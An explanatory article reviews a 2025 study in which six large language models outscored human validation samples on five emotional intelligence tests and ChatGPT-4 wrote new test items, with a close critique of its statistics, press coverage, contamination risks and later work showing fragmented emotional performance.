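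The researchers concluded that only regulation and a general ability score were reliable enough to interpret on their own. The other three subtests had internal consistencies of .55 to .66, which is low for decisions about individuals. An employer who rejects an applicant for poor "emotion understanding" would be relying on 20 questions that are only moderately consistent with one another.

Mortillaro and Schlegel later suggested that emotional intelligence may turn out to be an umbrella term for related but distinct skills, and that new tests may divide it further. They don't see this as a problem as long as researchers specify which skill they have measured and have a theory of how the skills are related.

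## How did Schlegel come to test large language models, and what did the study find?

Writing a test like the GECo by hand takes years. In 2023, Sommer, Schlegel and Mortillaro registered a project on using generative AI to create emotional intelligence tests.

In *Large language models excel at creating and solving emotional intelligence tests*, a June 2025 article in Medical Xpress, Schlegel said that many colleagues had begun trying out ChatGPT in their work, and "it felt natural to ask" how it would do on tests they had written for people. Researchers were also debating whether AI could have empathy. There was already one encouraging result: Elyoseph and colleagues had found that ChatGPT-3.5 beat the human average on a test that involves writing about how fictional characters would feel.

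Schlegel and colleagues preregistered a plan for ChatGPT-4 to take each test once, filing it publicly in advance. They later added five other models and repeated runs. They seem to have done so during peer review, because they submitted the paper in October 2024 but dated the models' runs to December 2024 and January 2025. Unplanned additions can let researchers pick the results they like best, but that is unlikely to explain the main finding, because every model beat the human average on every test.

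### Six models, five tests

Three of the tests were Schlegel's own: the Blends part of GEMOK and the GECo's regulation and management subtests. MacCann and Roberts published the other two in 2008, after trying them out on students in Australia.

One of these, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), has 42 short items with five options each. In most, the test-taker chooses what someone is likely to feel. When an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, for example, the best answer is relief. Six items instead give the emotion, and the test-taker chooses its most likely cause. In one of these, Quan is surprised while talking with his wife. The options include that she talked more than usual, raised unusual topics or told him news that was not what he thought it would be. All three are out of the ordinary, but only the last involves Quan expecting something else, which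 is necessary for surprise according to appraisal theory.

The other, the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), has 44 items about people in unpleasant situations, such as the man whose new colleagues are unfriendly.

Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, with the original instructions. The table gives the average percentage of the available points.

| Test | ChatGPT-o1 | DeepSeek V3 | Copilot 365 | ChatGPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | All models | People |
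|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 83 | 80 | 79 | 75 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 52 |
| STEU | 85 | 81 | 78 | 72 | 77 | 77 | 78 | 60 |
| GEMOK Blends | 87 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 87 | 83 | 85 | 67 |
| GECo Regulation | 89 | 82 | 92 | 87 | 89 | 78 | 86 | 56 |
| GECo Management | 74 | 85 | 75 | 82 | 68 | 67 | 75 | 45 |
| Average | 84 | 84 | 82 | 79 | 79 | 76 | 81 | 56 |

Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores are a record of what was in use at the start of 2025.

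The human figures come from the tests' original validation samples. A University of Geneva press release, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, wrongly describes people as taking the tests "in parallel" with the models. It gives the models' average as 82%. The validation samples were small, and most participants were young. The STEU sample was 200 Australian undergraduates, 112 of whom also made up the STEM sample. The GECo sample was 149 students and university staff with an average age of 22. Only the GEMOK sample, 180 online workers, was typically older.

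In the second half of the study, which allows a fairer comparison, 467 British and American adults, mostly in their thirties and forties, took the original tests, with short versions of the STEM and STEU. They averaged 62%, and on the STEM they scored 69% rather than 52%. The models still scored higher on all five tests, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

The two GECo subtests also exaggerate the gap, because people answer them by reporting what they would think or do, which can include habits such as brooding that a model doesn't have. On the three tests where test-takers choose the best answer, the models averaged 80% and the validation samples averaged 60%.

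Averages also hide the best human scores. On GEMOK Blends, the models scored one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six would score at least as high.

The models tended to do worse on the items that people found hard, with a correlation of .46. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the stories in similar ways. Flawed items could also produce this pattern, because both people and models would lose points on a question with two defensible answers.

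### ChatGPT-4 as a test writer

After ChatGPT-4 had worked through the five tests, the researchers gave it the correct answers to the items it got wrong and asked it to write new versions. They revised the prompts until the new items met the requirements for form, such as including the required emotions or coping strategies. ChatGPT-4 produced 105 scenarios, with answer options and scoring keys.

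To find out whether the new scenarios were just reworded originals, the researchers had 434 people rate pairs of old and new scenarios from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). Thirteen of the new scenarios, or 12%, scored 5 or more against at least one original. The closest match, at 6.7, was a story about losing a promotion to a less experienced colleague. In the original, a colleague gets promoted and becomes your supervisor. Five of the 18 new STEM scenarios were close to an original, but none of the 20 for GECo Management were.

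The 467 adults took part in five studies, one per test. Each person took the original and the ChatGPT version in random order, without knowing that AI had written one of them. They rated how clear and realistic the items were and sorted the scenarios by topic, which showed how varied the scenarios were. They also took a vocabulary test and a second emotional intelligence test.

Schlegel and colleagues used equivalence testing to find out whether the versions were equally good. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a small study can miss a real difference. The researchers set the largest difference they would consider negligible, which was 0.20 standard deviations (d = 0.20) for averages and .15 for correlations. They then checked whether the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction.

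Only difficulty was statistically equivalent, with people averaging 62% on the original tests and 63% on ChatGPT's versions. The other differences were all below d = 0.25. ChatGPT's items were slightly more realistic but less varied, and scores on them correlated less with vocabulary (.14, against .24 for the originals) and with the second emotional intelligence test (.24 against .32).

Clarity should have passed too, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.01, which is within the limit. The published figures would make sense if the analysis had used a limit of 0.20 points on the 100-point rating scale instead of 0.20 standard deviations. Schlegel and colleagues also write that no confidence interval went beyond 0.50, but the one they report for internal consistency reaches −0.55.

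The pooled results conceal much larger differences between individual tests:

| Test | Average score: original | Average score: ChatGPT | Internal consistency: original | Internal consistency: ChatGPT | Correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (short) | 69% | 93% | .48 | .58 | .35 |
| STEU (short) | 63% | 62% | .41 | .11 | .42 |
| GEMOK Blends | 68% | 47% | .57 | .43 | .27 |
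| GECo Regulation | 54% | 65% | .76 | .94 | .74 |
| GECo Management | 54% | 49% | .49 | .43 | .42 |

Overall difficulty was equivalent largely because an easy STEM and a hard GEMOK offset each other. A test on which people average 93% can barely separate good test-takers from excellent ones. The new STEU has the right difficulty, but its items are almost uncorrelated with one another.

The average correlation between versions was .46, which is modest for two versions of the same test, although Schlegel and colleagues call it strong. Measurement error is part of the reason it is low. Correcting for that error raises the correlation to about .9 for GECo Management but only to about .55 for GEMOK Blends, whose two versions may measure somewhat different things.

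In the Geneva press release, Schlegel says the new tests proved "as reliable, clear and realistic" as originals that had taken years to develop. The University of Bern's German version says "ähnlich zuverlässig" ("similarly reliable"), which is closer to the evidence. Ratings of clarity and realism support the claim for every test except GEMOK, whose original version did better on both. The reliability results support it only on average. The paper is more cautious. It recommends ChatGPT-4 for drafting a first pool of items but says the model cannot replace the pilot and validation studies that remove bad items.

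ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key for its own questions. On several of the new GEMOK items, only a few people chose the answer marked correct. Those items may be hard, or the key may be wrong, and we can't tell which from human scores alone.

### Schlegel's view of AI and empathy

Schlegel told Medical Xpress that solving and writing such tests "reflects a high level of conceptual understanding of emotions", but later in the interview made the weaker claim that models can at least "emulate" the emotional reasoning that sensitive conversations require. The paper likewise describes the models' answers as consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions, which leaves open how the models arrive at them.

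In *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a post for Springer Nature's research community, Schlegel and her colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, understanding what others feel, from affective empathy, feeling it with them. They think current models are capable of the first, but that the second "may remain out of reach". For many uses, such as mental health chatbots and care robots, they think it may be enough for a system to behave as if it understands and cares.

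They also argue that models have an advantage over people because a model can perform at its best every time. People's performance varies with mood, tiredness and stress, and people sometimes avoid noticing what others feel because it is uncomfortable. This is a lot to conclude from test items, and the researchers themselves cite evidence in the paper that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance.

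Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and the models were trained mainly on Western text, so answers scored as correct may be wrong in other cultures. Real conversations are also more ambiguous than test items and depend on people's personalities and histories. Schlegel said the team planned to study both problems next. In their press releases, both universities also call for experts to supervise any practical use.

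### Do high scores show understanding?

The models may have been trained on the test questions, because journals have published the full STEM, STEU and GEMOK item lists online. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) shows that this concern is realistic. It tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that models could recall items and scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. It did not cover the five emotional intelligence tests.

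The GECo results are slight evidence against memorisation, because the models did better on the copyrighted regulation items than on any of the published tests. But on those items the constructive thoughts are always the correct answers, and guessing earns half the points.

Schlegel and colleagues see the writing study as a more rigorous test of whether ChatGPT-4 knows about emotions. The model did more than repeat old questions, since people found no close original for 92 of the 105 scenarios. But it had access to the originals while writing, and the researchers gave the new items only to people, so the study doesn't measure how well any of the six models would answer unfamiliar questions.

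A model might also match the scoring key without having the skill. In Live Science's *New study claims AI 'understands' emotion better than us*, the security specialist Taimur Ijlal said that beating people on such a test means giving "the statistically expected answer more often". Most of the critics in that article work in business rather than emotion research, but the objection is still worth answering. Psychologists can check whether people with high scores also behave more skilfully, as Schlegel did with managers who responded to conflicts on camera. The LLM study didn't check this for models.

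Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* that text-only tests measure skill with emotional language, which is only part of emotional intelligence. Calming someone down or recovering from a tactless remark takes several turns of conversation, so a single question can't test it. The AI company Inflection AI funded their work.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025), a study by other researchers, tested whether stored information about users affects models' emotional reasoning. It rewrote STEM items as requests for advice, which are closer to ordinary use. A question about what Alex should do when anxious about a presentation became a message from an anxious user, and the correct answer shouldn't depend on who that user is.

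Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of test scores with conversation in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, a new set of 480 expert-written items in English and Chinese. On the questions with right and wrong answers, the models averaged between 40% and 64%. Because the questions were different from those in the older tests, these scores don't mean that newer models had got worse, but they do show that a score of 81% on the older tests didn't rule out frequent failure on other questions.

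Hidden emotions were especially hard, and no model got more than 38% of those items right in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying why, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the colleague's feeling as grievance, but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. Some people would agree with the models, so developers of new tests still have to justify their answer keys.

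Lv and colleagues also had evaluators compare the models' replies in emotional conversations. GPT-5 had one of the two best test scores but ranked eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2 ranked first in English despite getting only 47% on the test questions. In one conversation, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao put her hurt into words. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

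The ratings measure which reply evaluators preferred, and a comforting reply isn't always the most useful. GPT-5 ranked second in English for helping users regulate their emotions, so its practical style had some value. Every model scored higher on the test questions in Chinese than in English. The researchers work at Chinese universities, so translation may explain some of that gap. Still, the gap suggests that a score in one language doesn't reliably predict performance in another.
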